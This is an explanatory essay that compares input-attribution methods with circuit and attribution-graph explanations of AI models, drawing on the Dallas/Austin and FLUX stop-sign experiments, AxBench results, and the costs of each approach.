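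Explanatory faithfulness is hard to measure in real models. An explanation might give the intermediate state as "Texas", but in the model that state is a vector of several thousand numbers. Comparing the two requires a mapping between them, and a sufficiently flexible mapping can make almost any algorithm fit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require a causal chain without unexplained gaps. Published attribution graphs don't meet that requirement, because they contain error nodes and take the attention patterns as given.

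Many circuits don't reproduce the model's answers when the model is wrong. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and Zhang, 2026) compared several indirect-object circuits with GPT-2 small. The circuits matched the model's answer on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. A program that always returned the correct name would agree with the model on all its successes and none of its errors, so high agreement on successes is weak evidence about the process, and errors make a better test.

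### A fair comparison

A fair comparison of the two kinds of explanation requires a fixed question. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes input attributions as estimates of how sensitive the output is to small changes around one input, or of what each part of the input adds relative to a baseline the analyst chooses. Circuit methods estimate the effects of controlled changes inside the model. A user who wants to know which word to change will therefore probably need a different method from a developer who wants to know whether a model edit will spread to related questions.

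Researchers should use both explanations to predict the results of the same interventions, none of which were used to build either explanation. Some of the interventions need to change the prompt. Word scores can't be used to predict the effect of changing an internal feature, so a test made up only of internal changes would favor the process explanation from the start.

Both methods should also get the same amount of compute. If one gets 1,000 runs of the model, the other should too, perhaps to test combinations of words. The compute used to train transcoders also counts, though researchers can spread it over all the prompts they analyze.

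The comparison also needs a simple baseline, such as the model's confidence or the assumption that the model always answers correctly. Input scores, like swap tests, also need to be checked on a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects evidence that saliency maps (heat maps of input gradients) can look plausible even for randomized networks.

### Dallas and the white stop sign

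On the Dallas prompt, the explanations and the baseline make these predictions:

| Change | Scores for words | Two-step explanation | Assume a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| delete "Dallas" | "Austin" becomes less likely | "Austin" becomes less likely | none |
| write "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" | "Austin" becomes less likely | Sacramento | Sacramento |
| replace the Texas features with California features | none | Sacramento | Austin |

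Only the feature swap, which made the model answer "Sacramento", supports the process explanation beyond what someone could guess from knowing some geography. For a developer who wants to change what the model treats as the state, the process explanation is clearly more useful than the input-output attribution.

Deleting the word "Fact" from the start of the prompt is a better way to test whether the model needs it than reading a graph. Deletion measures the effect directly and takes one extra run. A graph could be wrong about this because it holds the attention patterns fixed, and deleting a word may change them.

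The stop-sign experiment comes close to a fair comparison for images. Mazur and colleagues fixed the target feature and the number of features to edit, and included simple rules for choosing which ones to edit. In FLUX.1[schnell], the graph had at most a small advantage over the best of these rules.

All the rival methods in that experiment selected features by their activations, so the experiment doesn't compare the graph with scores for words. Someone who only wants to know which words make the sign red could replace "stop sign" with "sign" in the prompt and look at the new pictures. That test wouldn't identify which features to edit to make the sign white while keeping it recognizable as a stop sign.

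Adding "the" to the caption and checking the pictures was enough to find the fault in the T5 version of the shape-drawing model, without examining the model's internals. A developer who wants to repair the fault also needs the explanation, which came from examining T5's vectors.

### Studies that ran both

Few studies have run both kinds of method on the same model and task. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) did so with Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each of 500 concepts, the methods had to distinguish passages that contained the concept from passages that didn't. Some of the passages without the concept were decoys that used a related word in a different sense. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

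| Method | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| gradient times input | 0.246 |
| integrated gradients | 0.426 |
| sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 |
| sparse autoencoder feature, chosen using labeled passages | 0.917 |
| word counts | 0.914 |
| linear probe | 0.940 |

The features beat the gradient methods by a wide margin, but the comparison doesn't test how well either explains an output. The gradient methods scored words by their effect on an extra classifier that the researchers trained on the model's activations. An AUC of 0.246 means passages without the concept usually ranked higher. Reversing that ranking would give 0.754, which is higher than the AUC of the feature chosen by its description.

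Word counts, which don't use the model, did about as well as the best feature. Part of their success probably comes from regularities in the test passages, most of which a language model wrote on request.

In *AxBench* (January 2025), Wu and colleagues also tested steering, to which the gradient methods don't apply. On a scale from 0 to 2, prompting the model to include the concept scored 0.894, and amplifying an autoencoder feature scored 0.165. However, *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines.

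Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether a known mechanism helps predict a model's mistakes on unfamiliar prompts. On the indirect-object task, they located the activations in Llama-3-8B-Instruct that encode whether the correct name comes first or second. They copied these activations from a new prompt into prompts the model had already answered correctly. If the model then chose the name in the expected position, they predicted it would also answer the new prompt correctly.

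They compared this method with the model's confidence on ten kinds of altered prompt. These are four of the results, again as AUC, with the best version of the confidence score in each case:

| Task | What changed | Confidence | Internal mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| indirect object | names from another language | 0.767 | 0.997 |
| is a price within a range? | currency format | 0.631 | 0.856 |
| multiple-choice knowledge | added distractor | 0.770 | 0.810 |
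| following an instruction | longer prompt | 0.931 | 0.860 |

The internal method did best in eight of the ten tests. Its advantage was largest on tasks whose mechanism researchers know well. On familiar multiple-choice questions, whose mechanism they know only in part, confidence did slightly better than the internal method (0.810 against 0.785).

This is the strongest evidence here that a process explanation can predict behavior on new inputs. But Huang and colleagues compared the explanation only with confidence and probes, so nobody knows whether attribution scores for the words of the prompt would have predicted the same mistakes.

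### Time, access and coverage

The methods differ greatly in what they cost and how much they explain:

| Method | Requirements | Cost | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| delete each of 20 sentences in turn | output probabilities | 21 runs | any prompt |
| gradient scores for inputs | weights | usually a few forward and backward passes | any prompt |
| Huang and colleagues' method with K comparison prompts | weights and a known mechanism | K times an ordinary answer | tasks with a known mechanism |
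| attribution graph for FLUX | weights and trained transcoders | up to 1,000 backward passes, about 40 minutes on an H100 graphics processor | one feature at one position, layer and denoising step |

Mazur and colleagues built roughly 150 graphs. At 40 minutes each, these would take 100 hours on one H100, not counting the time to train the 32 transcoders. Covering FLUX's single-stream blocks would take another 38 transcoders, which exceeded their budget.

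Deleting part of the input needs the least access to the model. If a company's service returns text but no probabilities, a user can still delete a sentence from the prompt and compare the answers, though it may take many samples to separate the effect from chance. Inspecting the features inside a closed model depends on the company that owns it.

A chatbot may search the web, call other programs or combine several models, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that explanations of a single network become less useful as the surrounding system gets more complicated. A user can still delete a sentence from the input and see how the whole system responds. A graph of one network would leave out the search results and the program that selected them.

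An input method returns scores for every prompt, but some of those scores are misleading. Lindsey and colleagues, by contrast, got satisfying insight from graphs on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends input attribution for triage, debugging and initial audits, but not as the only method when someone needs an explanation of the internal computation. That suggests using deletions to test many prompts and building graphs only for the few where a decision depends on the mechanism.

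Another option is to build explanations into the model during training. Steerling-8B traces its outputs to input words, concepts and training examples, and its concept module makes up 4% of its parameters. Madsen and colleagues expect that share to fall below 1% in the largest models. This approach avoids building a separate graph for every prompt, but it doesn't help with models already trained in the ordinary way.
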